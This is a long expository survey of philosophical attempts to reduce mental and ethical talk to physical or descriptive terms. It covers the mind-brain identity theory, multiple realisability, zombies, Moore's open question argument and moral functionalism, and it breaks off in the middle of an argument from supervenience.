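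Smart (1959), in *Sensations and brain processes*, argued that sensations are strictly identical with brain processes, in the sense in which 7 is identical with the smallest prime number greater than 5. A person who knows nothing about brains can still report a brain process, just as someone can talk about lightning without having heard of electricity. Smart thought the most serious objection was that a sensation must have some non-physical property by which we recognise it before we know anything about the brain. He answered that "I see a yellowish-orange after-image" means roughly that there is "something going on which is like what is going on when" I really see an orange, which leaves open whether the something is physical. Smart admitted that this answer works only if we can notice that two things are alike without knowing in what respect, and he was not sure that we can.

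Smart's case for identifying sensations with brain processes rests on simplicity. No experiment could refute epiphenomenalism, the view that sensations are separate from the brain processes that cause them and have no effects of their own. Smart compared it to the Victorian naturalist Philip Gosse's suggestion that the earth began about 4000 BC with its fossils already in the rocks. Both views fit every observation but leave a great many facts unexplained. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity Theory* describes a similar argument by Herbert Feigl, who thought that terms for sensations and terms for brain processes both refer to the immediately experienced quality itself. Since identity has no direction, Feigl could equally well say that experiences are really brain processes or that some brain processes are really experiences.

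### The argument of Armstrong and Lewis

In the 1960s David Armstrong and David Lewis independently replaced the appeal to simplicity with a deduction. Let N be a brain state that neurologists have described in detail.

1. Pain is the state that occupies a certain causal role. Injury typically causes it, and it typically causes wincing, complaining and attempts to make it stop. (This comes from the meaning of "pain".)
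2. The state that occupies this role is N. (This comes from physiology.)
3. So pain is N.

This has the same form as the engineer's conclusion that being primed is the closed state of relay 1. Here too, Lewis's method of defining several terms at once lets a mental state's role be defined partly by reference to other mental states. The method also handles the umbrella example, since belief and desire can be the first and second members of a pair of states that together produce behaviour.

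Lewis's *An Argument for the Identity Theory* (1966) gives a reason to think that experiences are physical even before anyone has found which brain states they are. By definition, pain has typical effects on behaviour, and the movements of a body are physical events. If physics can explain every physical event that has an explanation, nothing non-physical is needed to explain these movements. Lewis concluded that whatever produces them is physical. An epiphenomenalist could say that a non-physical experience always accompanies the brain state, by a law of nature, and so has the same effects. Lewis replied that this would at best add a second pain alongside the physical one, whereas the epiphenomenalist denies that any pain is physical.

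The argument then depends on its first premise. Lewis credits the behaviourists with discovering that the links between pain and its usual causes and effects are partly a matter of what the word means. But he requires only that they hold *typically*, so a perfect actor may pretend to be in pain and a total paralytic may be in pain without showing it. His evidence is the platitudes that everybody knows about the mind. He suggests defining mental terms by most of these rather than all, so that a few errors do no harm, and argues that if nearly all of them were false, we would say there were no such states. Many people find this plausible for belief, but it is less clear that someone with a toothache would say there was no such thing as pain.

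The definition's description of behaviour may itself imply something mental. "She kicked the ball to her teammate", for example, implies that she had a purpose. Lewis, in *Reduction of Mind* (1994), suggests saying more neutrally that her body moved in such a way that, given flat ground and a suitably placed ball and teammate, her foot would have sent the ball within the teammate's reach. This could be true of a mindless machine, so it does not bring mental terms back into the definition.

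### Pain in an octopus

Meanwhile Putnam had questioned whether there was any such state as N for physiologists to find. In an essay of 1967, which he later reprinted, Putnam (1975), in *The nature of mental states*, argued roughly as follows:

1. If pain is a physical state of the brain, then every creature in pain has a brain in that state, and no creature has one without being in pain.
2. Mammals, reptiles and octopuses feel pain, and creatures on other planets may too.
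3. It is very unlikely that the brains of all these creatures share a physical state that occurs only in pain.
4. So pain is probably not a physical state of the brain.

One could join the different states with "or" and call the result a single state, but Putnam thought this did not deserve to be taken seriously. His argument also did not depend on pain in particular. The identity theorist identifies every psychological state with a brain state, so she would be wrong if even one, such as hunger, involved different brain states in a mammal and an octopus. Philosophers use the term "multiple realisability" for the general idea that different states can play the same role.

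Putnam proposed instead that pain is a functional state, specified by a table of probabilities. A simple creature, for example, might be either calm or sore. If something hits it while it is calm, it becomes sore with probability 0.9. While sore, it pulls away from whatever touches it, and each minute it becomes calm again with probability 0.1. A system made of nerves or relays could satisfy this table. So could a body with a soul, so Putnam's hypothesis does not imply that everything is physical.

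Putnam's proposal is close to Lewis's, except that Putnam identifies pain with having some state that plays the role, while Lewis identifies it with the state that plays the role. Lewis calls this a superficial dispute about names. But Putnam offered his view as an empirical hypothesis about what pain is, not as an analysis of the concept.

In 1974 Jerry Fodor used the argument against Nagel's bridge laws. Economists have general laws about monetary exchange, but people may pay with coins, notes, cheques or strings of shells. A bridge law for "monetary exchange" would therefore need a long list of physically unrelated events joined by "or". Fodor argued that such a list is not a genuine kind of thing in physics, and that the bridge law would therefore not be a law.

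This is a scarcity objection, in Butterfield and Gomes's sense, to short and unified definitions. It does not show that minds could differ while bodies stay the same, or that no definition exists, however long.

### Definitions for one species at a time

Lewis accepted that pain may be one state in humans and another in Martians, but thought the claim "pain is N" need only be narrowed to "pain in humans is N". Physicists similarly say that temperature *in gases* is mean molecular kinetic energy, since the temperature of a solid or of empty space involves something else. These identities still link types of state, so Lewis saw no need to retreat to the view that only individual pains are identical with individual brain events.

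Lewis also wanted to allow for a madman whose pain has unusual causes and effects. The madman is in pain if he is in the state that occupies the pain role for the appropriate population. Choosing that population is hard. According to *David Lewis, Anesthesia by Genocide* (2011), Lewis named four considerations: that it consists of us, that it includes the creature, that the creature is not exceptional in it, and that it is a natural kind such as a species. If the state that is normal in a population can change when some of its members die, a madman's pain might stop because of deaths elsewhere, with no change in his own brain. Someone who thinks that whether you are in pain now depends only on you will find this hard to accept.

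Kim argued in 1992 that we should reduce psychology separately for each species. He compared pain to jade, which is two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. If every sample in a test happened to be jadeite, the test would tell us little about nephrite. Similarly, if pain is present exactly when a creature is in state N, O or P, and we cannot generalise over this list, then we cannot generalise over pain either. Fodor replied in 1997 that creatures with very different insides do obey the same psychological laws, although he admitted that he did not know why.

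Lewis agreed with Kim that the property all sufferers share does not cause anything. If meat in Footscray cooks because someone fries it, it is absurd to add that it also cooks because it has the property of being either fried in Footscray or boiled in Bundoora. But on this view human pain and Martian pain share only a role, as the primed states of the relay and transistor boxes do, and that would hardly satisfy someone who wants to know whether an octopus suffers as we do.

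### Definitions with "or"

Elliott Sober's 1999 reply to Putnam and Fodor, which made the point that a deduction may contain "or", also concerned explanation. Putnam had argued in 1975 that geometry explains why a rigid square peg just under an inch wide passes through a one-inch square hole but not through a round hole one inch across. The peg's diagonal is about 1.4 inches, and it makes no difference what the peg is made of. Putnam thought a description of its atoms would obscure this with irrelevant detail. Sober answered that the atomic explanation gives more detail about this peg, while the geometrical one covers more pegs. Which we prefer depends on what we want to know, so having a general explanation does not show that physics fails to explain each case.

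This seems correct, and it limits what multiple realisability can prove. Physiologists could not define pain for every possible creature, because they do not know everything that could realise it. But someone who doubts whether Mrs Okafor has a headache does not need such a general definition.

### How much do brains really vary?

Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro questioned the evidence for multiple realisability in *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016). On their view, two brains count as different realisers of pain only if they do the same thing in relevantly different ways, so a physical difference between them is not enough. For example, two corkscrews that differ only in colour are not different realisers of a corkscrew, because colour plays no part in removing corks, but a lever corkscrew and a rack-and-pinion corkscrew may be different realisers.

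Lewis had given a similar warning. Suppose two calculators of the same design have a switch that selects which register stores the number to be carried, and one uses register A while the other uses register B. We could say that different states play the carrying role in the two machines, or that in both machines the state of whichever register the switch selects plays it. If some people do a certain kind of thinking on the left side of the brain and others on the right, a description of the second sort may cover both.

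Putnam's own example also shows that whether two things count as the same depends on how closely they are described. He noted that the octopus and the mammal evolved strikingly similar eyes from different kinds of cell, and admitted that evolution might have produced a common basis for pain too. Yet the light-sensitive cells face the light in an octopus's eye and face away from it in ours. If a critic of the identity theory describes pain roughly and brains closely, the two will fail to match for that reason alone. But the identity theorist still has to find an actual state at a fair level of detail. Polger's *Are Sensations Still Brain Processes?* reassessed Smart's paper and the identity theory after fifty years, and few philosophers would now say that Putnam's argument settles the matter without more neuroscience.

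### Why pain hurts

If physiologists found N and showed that it does everything in the pain role, someone could still wonder why N hurts. Joseph Levine called this the explanatory gap in 1983. Once we know how moving molecules expand mercury, burn skin and boil water, we have explained heat, because by "heat" we meant whatever does these things. But pain seems to involve more than what it does, and the theory of N does not explain why N feels like pain rather than like a tickle or nothing at all.

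Frank Jackson posed a related challenge in a 1982 thought experiment. Mary lives in a room where she sees only black and white, and she learns every physical fact about colour and colour vision. When she first sees something red, she seems to learn what it is like to see red. If she has learned a new fact, then not all facts are physical.

Lewis (1983), in *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"*, held that knowing what an experience is like is a set of abilities, such as recognising and imagining the experience, rather than possession of information. He compares us to a device that stores information and has a separate mechanism for making templates from the patterns it meets. The device may hold a complete description of a pattern and still have no template for it. Meeting the pattern gives it a new ability but no new information. This would explain how Mary could change without learning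 a fact, but it may not be right. On seeing red for the first time, Mary could apparently wonder whether other people's experiences are like *this*, and that looks like a question about a fact.

David Chalmers's argument, from 1996, concerns zombies, which in philosophy are creatures physically identical to us but without any experiences.

1. We can conceive of a world with all the physical facts of ours but no consciousness, and no amount of reasoning uncovers a contradiction in it.
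2. If we can conceive of a world in this way, it is possible.
3. If such a world is possible, the physical facts do not fix the facts about consciousness.
4. So materialism is false.

A materialist can reject the second step, since we seem able to conceive of water that is not H₂O, although such water is impossible. Chalmers replies that we misdescribe what we conceive, which is really a possible world where some other clear, drinkable liquid fills the lakes. Saul Kripke had pointed out in the 1970s that we cannot redescribe pain in this way, because whatever feels like pain is pain, whereas something can look like water without being water.

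Lewis answers Kripke by comparing a time when you were in severe pain with a situation as similar as possible in which a different state occupied the pain role in you. Lewis thinks you could not tell which situation you were in without laborious investigation. If "pain" could name only the state that actually plays the role, you would not have been in pain in the other situation, and you would surely have noticed. He concludes that "pain" names whatever state occupies the role. His opponents can agree that you would have said the same things in both situations and still deny that you must have felt the same.

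In *Troubles with Functionalism*, Block describes the functionalists' complaint that behaviourism is too liberal, because it ascribes minds to things that lack them, and turns it against functionalism. Suppose that a billion people with radios each do the work of one nerve cell, so that together they satisfy the table of states for a mind. By the functional definition, this population as a whole could be in pain. Many people find that incredible, but if we did not already know that a kilogram or so of nerve cells could be in pain, we would find that hard to believe too.

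### Must a reduction be deducible?

These arguments assume that other reductions have something that the reduction of consciousness lacks, and in 2001 Chalmers and Jackson defended that assumption. They relied on an ideal reasoner like the one in Chalmers's later *Constructing the World*. From her starting truths, including the truth that there is nothing further, she can work out that a clear, drinkable liquid fills the lakes and that it consists of H₂O. Since she understands the word "water", she can conclude that water is H₂O. Chalmers and Jackson hold that no comparable reasoning leads from the physical truths alone to the conclusion that someone is in pain.

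They were answering Block and Robert Stalnaker, who had argued in 1999 that even ordinary reductions do not work like this. The physical truths about H₂O do not imply that nothing else fills the same role. For example, a non-physical substance might also be present in every lake. Scientists reject this possibility because it is needlessly complicated, not because the meaning of "water" rules it out. On this view, we justify "water is H₂O" partly by simplicity, as Smart justified the identity of sensations with brain processes, and the lack of a deduction is not a special problem for materialists.

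Block and Stalnaker are right that a list of physical truths does not imply its own completeness. Similarly, an engineer needs to know that her wiring diagram leaves nothing out, but once she knows this, she can deduce the rest. Chalmers and Jackson include completeness among their premises, so they can say that simplicity helps us discover what the world contains and that the deduction comes afterwards.

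Adding completeness does not settle the case of pain, though. The reasoner can deduce that Mrs Okafor is in pain, as Armstrong and Lewis would, if "pain" means the state that plays a certain role, but not if it means something more. So the dispute about deduction depends on the first premise of their argument.

We may also be unable to deduce something because we don't yet know enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Mind/Brain Identity Theory* cites C. D. Broad's remark that, as far as anyone then knew, the properties of salt could not be deduced from those of sodium and chlorine. It adds that even where everything follows from physical laws, the consequences may be too complicated to predict. Chalmers can reply that Broad's doubt concerned how salt behaves, which is the sort of thing physics explains, and that if we knew more about how N behaves, we could still not deduce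 that it hurts.

### Does the gap matter?

Some materialists accept that there is an explanatory gap but deny that it counts against them. Putnam observed that if we say only that light accompanies electromagnetic radiation, we can ask why the two occur together, but if light *is* the radiation, there is no connection to explain. Similarly, someone who identifies pain with N need not explain why N comes with pain, just as no one needs to explain why Mark Twain was always in the same room as Samuel Clemens. This is a good answer to a request for a link between two things, but Levine also asked why we should believe that pain and N are the same thing.

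Brian Loar and David Papineau argued that the gap between pain and the physical facts lies in our concepts. We think of pain in two ways, by describing its causes and by recognising it when we have it. Even if both ways of thinking pick out the same brain state, N, we cannot get from one to the other by reasoning alone, because the second depends on having had the experience. Chalmers objected in 2007 that if zombies, our physical duplicates without consciousness, have such concepts, the concepts do not explain why our situation seems to differ from theirs. If zombies lack them, the physical facts do not explain why we have them. A materialist will answer that zombies are impossible, so the objection may persuade only those who already accept Chalmers's earlier argument.

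Illusionists go further and discard part of the discourse. Keith Frankish gave the view its name in 2016, though Daniel Dennett had defended a version of it for decades. Illusionists accept that people see colours, dislike injuries and report headaches, but deny that experiences have private, indescribable qualities beyond their effects on us. They try to explain in physical terms why we think they do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to a change in medicine, when doctors still recognised patients' symptoms but attributed them to psycho-neural disorder instead of possession by demons. Place's treatment of the green after-image was a modest step in this direction.

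Illusionists seek to reduce only a favoured subset of our claims about the mind, and they reject the rest. Whether this is fair depends on whether the rejected claims are theories about experience or descriptions of it. Putnam held that one can hallucinate a pink elephant but not a pain, because a situation that we cannot tell apart from being in pain counts as being in pain. If he is right, the illusion of a pain would hurt as much as a pain. An illusionist can agree that it hurts and say that we are mistaken about what the hurting consists in, but then she must explain how physical states make us misjudge something so familiar.

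### Opinion and experiment

Philosophers remain divided. In a 2020 survey of philosophers by David Bourget and Chalmers, about 52% of respondents accepted or leaned towards physicalism about the mind, and 32% favoured non-physicalism. On consciousness, about 33% favoured functionalism, 22% dualism, 13% the identity theory, 8% panpsychism (the view that mind is present throughout nature) and 5% eliminativism. About 62% thought there is a "hard problem" of explaining consciousness, so many physicalists must think so too. The survey measures philosophers' opinions rather than the soundness of their arguments, but it shows that neither side's view can be assumed without argument.

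Neuroscientists have meanwhile tried to identify which brain processes accompany experience. In 2025 *Nature* published a study in which supporters of two rival theories agreed in advance on what each theory predicted. The researchers showed images to 256 people and recorded their brain activity. According to integrated information theory, areas at the back of the brain should stay synchronised for as long as a person sees an image, but the recordings did not show this. According to global neuronal workspace theory, the front of the brain should respond strongly when the image disappears as well as when it appears, but it mostly did not.

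Work of this kind can supply the second premise of Armstrong and Lewis's argument by identifying the state that plays the role, but it cannot supply the first. Researchers have to rely on what people say and do to tell when those people are conscious. An epiphenomenalist and an identity theorist could therefore accept every recording in the study and still disagree about whether the recordings captured the experiences themselves or only their causes.

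## Reducing ethical discourse to description

Suppose a surveyor tells a council officer that draining a pond would flood two cottages and that leaving it alone would harm nobody. The officer concludes that the council ought not to drain it. Anyone with the right instruments can check the surveyor's report, but the word "ought" appears only in the officer's conclusion, and no instrument measures what it stands for.

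In 1740 Hume complained that writers on morals pass from sentences with "is" to sentences with "ought" without explaining how they deduce one from the other. Padoa's method shows why the deduction fails. We can interpret "ought" so that the council ought to drain the pond, or so that it ought not to, without changing the meaning of any word in the surveyor's report. The report is true on both interpretations but the officer's conclusion is true on only one, so the report does not imply the conclusion. Some sentences containing "ought" do follow from the report, such as "Draining the pond would flood two cottages, or everyone ought to pay more tax", but only because we could put any sentence after "or".

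A definition would close the gap:

1. Draining the pond would do more harm than leaving it alone, which the council could do instead.
2. An act is wrong if and only if it does more harm than some available alternative.
3. So draining the pond is wrong.

The argument is valid, but a doubter will ask about line 2. If the officer merely stipulates it, she has given "wrong" a new meaning. If she asserts it as a moral belief, she must justify it, and she can't do that with reports about ponds. Line 2 helps the doubter only if it is true because of what "wrong" means, or because inquiry has shown that being wrong and doing avoidable harm are the same property.

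### The open question argument

In *Principia Ethica*, Moore (1903) offered an argument meant to rule out both possibilities. He stated it for "good" because he thought that "good" was the basic moral word and that we could define the others in terms of it (Sinclair 2019). Pigden's *Desiring to Desire* separates the premises the argument needs. The argument runs roughly as follows, where X is any description without moral words, such as "pleasant".

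1. Someone who understands every word in the question "Are X things good?" can still doubt the answer.
2. If two expressions have the same meaning, every competent speaker can see this by reflecting.
3. So "good" does not mean X. If it did, nobody who understood the words could doubt that X things are good, just as nobody can doubt that bachelors are unmarried.
4. The meaning of a predicate is the property it stands for, so predicates with different meanings stand for different properties.
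5. So being good is not the same property as being X.

Moore tested the argument on a definition he found fairly plausible, that to be good is to be what we desire to desire. Pigden traces this definition to a paper Russell read in 1897 to the Apostles, a Cambridge discussion society. Moore pointed out that we can ask whether it is good to desire to desire something. If the definition were correct, we would be asking whether we desire to desire to desire to desire it, but he thought nobody who asks the question has anything so complicated in mind.

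G. E. Moore concluded that goodness is simple. In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of *Principia Ethica*, he compares it with yellow. We can define a horse by listing its parts and how they fit together, but yellow has no parts, and someone who has never seen it will not learn what it is from a description of light waves.

The same chapter contains an older argument, which Moore took from Henry Sidgwick. Bentham seemed to define "right" as "conducive to the general happiness", and his fundamental principle was that general happiness is the right end of action. Substituting the definition into the principle turns it into the claim that general happiness is the end conducive to general happiness, which gives no reason to pursue it. Moore allowed that Bentham's principle might still be true, but objected that the definition could not support it.

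Prior, in *The Naturalistic Fallacy*, thought that Moore had exposed an inconsistency in some naturalists but had not disproved naturalism, the view that moral properties are natural ones. These naturalists are inconsistent because they want a principle to be true by definition and also to be a reason for acting. Pigden points out that someone who defines "good" as "what we desire to desire" need not want both, and may only be trying to explain why people who think something good usually have some motive to pursue it.

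### Is the question really open?

William Frankena replied in 1939 that Moore had begged the question. Moore accused his opponents of the "naturalistic fallacy" of confusing goodness with some other property. But people can confuse two properties only if there are two, and his opponents think there is one. Frankena's objection is fair as a complaint about the name "naturalistic fallacy". Pigden denies that it undermines the open question argument, whose first premise is only that people can understand a doubt, which a naturalist can admit.

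A more damaging reply, the paradox of analysis, concerns step 2. If every competent speaker can see that an analysis of a concept is correct, it teaches nobody anything. If some cannot, then by step 2 the original expression and its analysis differ in meaning, so the analysis is wrong. Every analysis is therefore either uninformative or false. This was awkward for Moore, who spent much of his career analysing concepts.

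Most philosophers respond by giving up step 2. People who can count well need some time to see that Frege's definition of a natural number fits the numbers they know. If it can still be a correct analysis, then a definition of "good" might also be correct even if it leaves competent speakers in doubt for years.

Step 4 fails for a different reason. "Water" and "H₂O" differ in meaning but stand for the same substance. Bob Durrant noted in 1970 that Moore's argument needs this step, and that we have no reason to accept it unless a predicate's meaning is just the property it stands for. Philosophers known as Cornell realists used this point to propose that goodness is a natural property that we identify by inquiry, not by thinking about the word.

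Someone who takes this second route needs to give the doubter some evidence. For the temperature of argon, we could measure how much heat the gas absorbed, but it is much less clear what observation would show that wrongness is avoidable harm and not, say, the breaking of certain rules. Someone who takes the route of meaning needs a definition that fits how competent speakers use the word, and one that strikes many of them as false probably doesn't. Pigden rebuilds Moore's argument on this weaker basis. If some competent speakers can conceive of a thing that is X and not good, that is evidence, though not proof, that "good" does not mean X.

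### What we would desire to desire

*Realism Moral* (2014) lists the usual candidates for a natural property identical with value: being pleasant, being something people prefer, being something they would still prefer if fully informed, and being something that an impartial spectator would approve of. Lewis chose a relative of the third. According to Pigden, he joked in 1989 that he was the person Moore had warned people against, before reading out a paper that defended almost exactly the definition Moore had attacked. In *Dispositional Theories of Value*, the definition is roughly that, for anything x of the appropriate kind,

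x is a value if and only if, under ideal conditions, we would be disposed to value x.

To value something, for Lewis, is to desire to desire it. A smoker who wishes she had no craving desires cigarettes without valuing them. Conditions are ideal when we imagine the thing, and life with it and without it, as fully and vividly as possible. We can now derive a claim about value from claims about psychology:

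1. Honesty is the kind of thing that people can desire.
2. If we imagined as fully as possible what it is like to live honestly and dishonestly, we would desire to desire honesty.
3. So honesty is a value.

Neither premise contains a moral word, as long as "ideal" is not defined in moral terms. If ideal conditions were those in which people value what is really valuable, the definition would be circular, so Lewis has to describe them in terms of imagination alone. He therefore assumes that vivid imagination is what makes our second-order desires worth following. A critic might prefer calmness or sympathy, and these could give different results.

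The definition also assumes that "we" would agree. Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, treats this as a recurring problem for such theories. If half of us would desire to desire honesty and half would not, either nothing settles whether honesty is a value or it is a value for some people and not for others. In the second case, two people who seem to be arguing about honesty may both be right.

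Pigden applies his version of Moore's argument to this definition. Martin Luther would have found it ridiculous to judge what is good by the desires of sinful human beings, however vividly they imagined things, and he does not seem to have contradicted himself. Lewis replied that we have not really imagined such a case until we describe something bad that ideal people would value. Pigden tries to supply a case. Given what we do to other species, he argues, it is at least conceivable that human extinction would be a good thing, yet even ideal human beings would hardly desire to desire it. The example counts against the definition as an account of what "value" means, but it is a weaker objection to someone who offers the definition as an explication.

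Lewis admitted that his account did not perfectly fit the ordinary idea of a value. People tend to expect that anyone who properly understood a value would have to want it, whatever sort of mind they had. Lewis thought nothing has that power, so strictly speaking Mackie was right that there are no values. But he also thought that what we would value under ideal conditions comes close enough to deserve the name, just as a relay that stays closed for twelve seconds can still count as the primed state in a theory that says the state lasts ten.

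### Interests counted equally

Lewis defines value but not rightness. Smith (1989) suggests deriving a theory of rightness partly from a theory of value like Lewis's. In *Moral Realism*, Railton (1986) starts with what is good for a person and then builds an account of rightness.

His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and longs for a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated and does not know it, and milk would make him worse. Now imagine Lonnie-Plus, who is Lonnie with complete and vivid knowledge of his own body and circumstances and no defects in reasoning about means and ends. Railton does not ask what Lonnie-Plus wants for himself, since someone who knows everything has no use for a library. He asks what Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want if he were about to step into Lonnie's shoes. The answer is clear fluids, because of certain facts about dehydration and Lonnie's stomach.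 These facts give Lonnie an *objective interest* in clear fluids. Railton's definitions are then roughly these:

- Something is good for a person if and only if it would satisfy one of her objective interests.
- An act is morally right to the degree that it approximates what it would be rational to approve, with full and vivid information, if the interests of everyone affected counted equally.

Suppose the council can either close the street to traffic or leave it open. Closing it would benefit four households by 3 units each, because their children could play outside, and would harm the fifth household, which runs a shop, by 5 units. The total is 4 × 3 − 5 = 7, which is more than the 0 units from leaving it open, so closing the street is right.

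This conclusion follows from facts about what is good for five households, but only because the definition allows gains to some people to outweigh losses to others. Someone who thinks we should choose the option whose worst-off household does best would compare −5 with 0 and leave the street open. Railton acknowledges that his argument presupposes a particular moral theory and needs a strong assumption about comparing one person's interests with another's. A doubter who accepts every fact about the street could therefore still reject the result on moral grounds.

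Railton does not claim that his definitions are evident to anyone who understands the words, so Moore's question can stay open. He wants us to judge them by what they explain. Another traveller, Tad, is in the same state as Lonnie but wants clear fluids, and he perks up while Lonnie stays listless. Lonnie's beliefs about his own interest cannot explain the difference, because he is convinced that he needs milk. In the same way, a society that ignores the interests of some group runs a risk of unrest, whatever its members think about justice. We also explain a roof's collapse by saying that the rafters ought to have been thicker, and nobody finds that "ought" mysterious, since it means only that a roof of that design needs thicker rafters to bear that much snow.

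The comparison with rafters also shows a drawback of the account, since a person who doesn't care whether the roof stays up has no reason to buy thicker rafters. Hume described a "sensible knave" who breaks his word whenever it benefits him, and Railton accepts that such a man could agree that his conduct is unjust and still ask why he should care. Anyone who thinks that moral facts must give every rational person a reason to act will object that Railton is no longer talking about morality. Railton replies that this requirement is a philosophical thesis about morality, and that we can give it up while morality remains important to nearly everyone.

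### All the moral words at once

Lewis and Railton each define one or two moral words by a formula. Frank Jackson instead applied Lewis's method of simultaneous definition to all moral words. Jackson and Pettit (2023), in *Moral Functionalism*, begin with folk morality, what people ordinarily believe about right and wrong. It has three types of clause. Input clauses go from descriptions to moral verdicts, for example that inflicting suffering is bad. Internal clauses connect moral words, for example that what is best is always permissible. Output clauses connect moral beliefs with behaviour, for example that people who believe they ought to stop eating meat tend to become vegetarians.

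Let T(M₁, ..., Mₙ) be the whole of folk morality, with M₁ to Mₙ as its moral words. Replace these words with variables, and let xᵢ be the variable that replaces "right". Then

y is right if and only if ∃x₁ ... ∃xₙ (y has xᵢ ∧ T(x₁, ..., xₙ)).

The right-hand side contains no moral word. In plain English, to be right is to have the property that fills the place of "right" in folk morality.

We can see how a moral claim follows by looking for the property that fills the place of "wrong" in a very small folk morality. We test four candidates in the table.

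| Candidate for being wrong | Clause that rules it out |
|---|---|
| being against the law | Torturing someone for fun is wrong even where it is legal. |
| being an act of cruelty | Letting a child drown to keep one's clothes dry is wrong, even if the motive is only laziness. |
| doing avoidable harm or happening on a Tuesday | People who believe an act is wrong tend to be reluctant to do it, and Tuesdays have no such effect. |
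| doing avoidable harm | none so far |

If the fourth candidate is the only property that fits, then wrongness is avoidable harm, and the surveyor's report implies that draining the pond is wrong. Unlike the officer's stipulation, this definition is supported by an argument. But suppose we add the clause that it is wrong to punish someone we know to be innocent, even to prevent a riot. Punishing one person may do less harm than the riot would, so the fourth candidate fails too.

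Utilitarians hold that we ought to do whatever produces the most happiness. Jackson and Pettit observe that when a clause of folk morality conflicts with this view, utilitarians argue that the clause will not survive careful reflection, while their critics insist that it will. If utilitarians won every such argument, their view would be fully vindicated. Jackson and Pettit take this as evidence that the clauses give moral words their meaning. They therefore define the words by *mature* folk morality, what folk morality would become once people had removed its inconsistencies and given up attitudes they rightly saw as mistaken.

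The word "rightly" is a problem for a reducer. If mature folk morality is whatever people would end up agreeing on, we can describe it without moral words, but people might agree because of propaganda or exhaustion. If it is what they would agree on after *improving* their views, the definition uses a moral idea to explain moral ideas. Jackson and Pettit could specify the process in neutral terms, such as consistency and full information, but they would then be making the same sort of assumption about good conditions for judgement that Lewis had to make.

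Michael Smith raised a further problem for this kind of definition in 1994, using colours as his first example. Each colour lies between two neighbours on the colour wheel and makes things look a certain way. Once we replace every colour word with a variable, our descriptions of red and yellow become the same, so the definitions no longer tell them apart. This is the permutation problem, which resembles the case of the box whose theory treated "left" and "right" symmetrically.

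Suppose folk morality contained only two clauses, that every act is right or wrong and that no act is both. Any property an act has, paired with its opposite, fits these clauses as rightness and wrongness, so by the formula above the act is right. The pair fits equally well the other way round, so the act is also wrong. Lewis's requirement of a unique fit would avoid this result, but then "right" and "wrong" would name nothing.

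The natural reply is that the input clauses distinguish "right" from "wrong", since torturing someone for fun is wrong and not right. Smith doubted that what everyone agrees about morality would contain enough detail once we had removed all the moral words. People dispute the detailed clauses, and many of the undisputed ones use words such as "cruel" or "fair", which we would also have to remove. The reply works better for moral words than for colour words, because we can say a good deal about wrong acts without using the word "wrong". But the reply makes some fairly specific moral opinions part of the word's meaning.

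### Moral Twin Earth

Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet like ours except that the clear liquid in its lakes is another substance, XYZ, instead of H₂O. People there call it "water". When they say "Water is not H₂O", they do not contradict us, because their word stands for a different substance. In the early 1990s Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons adapted this thought experiment to ask whether "right" works in the same way.

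1. Suppose that on Earth the property that guides our use of "right" is doing the least harm.
2. On Moral Twin Earth, people also use "right" to decide what to do and to praise and blame one another. But the property that guides their use is obedience to certain rules, one of which forbids punishing the innocent.
3. If "right" stands for whatever property guides its use, as "water" stands for whatever substance fills the lakes, then our word and theirs stand for different properties.
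4. In that case, when we say that it is right to punish an innocent person to prevent a riot, and they say that it is not, we are not disagreeing.
5. But we plainly are disagreeing.
6. So "right" does not stand for whatever property guides its use.

The argument was aimed at the Cornell realists, who had compared moral words with "water". Horgan and Timmons later used it against Jackson, whose definition seems to give moral words different meanings on the two planets if the planets' mature moralities differ.

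Jackson and Pettit partly accept the consequence. They hope that reflection will bring people's moral beliefs together, but they allow that it might leave several stable moralities, in which case some apparent moral disagreements would be merely verbal. They add that every theory faces this possibility, because whether two people mean the same thing by a word is always an empirical question, as dictionary compilers know. This is true, but the consequence is still odd. If dictionary compilers found that the Twin Earthers used "right" to settle what to do, to blame one another and to teach their children, they would surely translate it as "right", even if the two planets disagreed about innocent people and riots.

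Jackson and Pettit suggest that moral language is useful because it helps people who live together settle conflicts of interest. A naturalist might do better to hold that a word means "right" if it does this job, and that the two planets disagree about what to do even if their words stand for different properties. But she would then be explaining the disagreement by what people use the word for, which is close to the expressivist's explanation.

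### Are normative facts missing?

Derek Parfit argued in *On What Matters* (2011) that a fact about what someone ought to do cannot be identical to a natural fact. Suppose you wake in a burning hotel and can save your life only by jumping into a canal. Jumping would best fulfil the desires you would have if you were fully informed, and Parfit thought it is also true that you ought to jump. The first fact concerns the causes and effects of jumping, and he held that no fact of that kind could be the same as the second. On his view, a complete description of your situation in natural terms would leave out what you have reason to do.

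He also argued that such a reduction would make utilitarianism trivial. Utilitarians think they make an important claim when they say that acts that produce the most happiness are right. But if being right just *is* producing the most happiness, they ascribe to these acts only the property they have already mentioned, and we cannot learn anything further about the acts from their claim.

The obvious reply is that "Water is H₂O" was informative, although it too mentions only one substance. Parfit answered that "heat" meant whatever played a certain role, as Levine had also noted, so the concept left open what played it. When scientists discovered that molecular motion does, they learned how two different things are related, the motion and the role. He thought that the concept of rightness leaves no such question open.

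This answer works less well against Jackson and Pettit's reduction. For them, "right" means having the property, whichever it is, that fills a certain place in folk morality, so their concept does leave a gap for a property to fill. Parfit would have to say that filling the place is not enough to make a property normative. The dispute is then much like the one about pain, where Levine could accept everything about the role of a brain state and still ask why it hurts. But we feel pain, whereas nobody claims to feel the normative fact about the canal as something separate from the fire, the drop and the wish to live, so it is easier to suspect that the reduction of the normative fact leaves nothing out.

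Butterfield and Gomes could accept Parfit's description of ordinary thought and still defend a reduction, since they do not require a role to capture a concept's meaning. But in ethics this concession makes the reduction less useful. Someone who doubts whether she ought to keep a promise gains little from learning that she "ought" to in a sense that lacks the feature she was wondering about.

### From supervenience to identity

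Jackson also argued that moral properties must be descriptive even if nobody ever finds a satisfactory definition. He relied on the supervenience of the moral on the descriptive, which hardly anyone denies. If one act is wrong and another is not, they must differ in some way that we can describe without moral words.

To illustrate the argument, suppose that acts differ only in whether they cause pain and whether they break a promise, which gives 2 × 2 = 4 kinds of act. By supervenience, either all acts of one kind are right or none are, so the right acts must be some selection from the four kinds. There are 2⁴ = 16 selections, and we can describe each without moral words. For example, if the right acts are the two painless kinds, then an act is right if and only if it causes no pain. One of the sixteen descriptions must be correct, though we may not know which.

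The general argument has the same shape.

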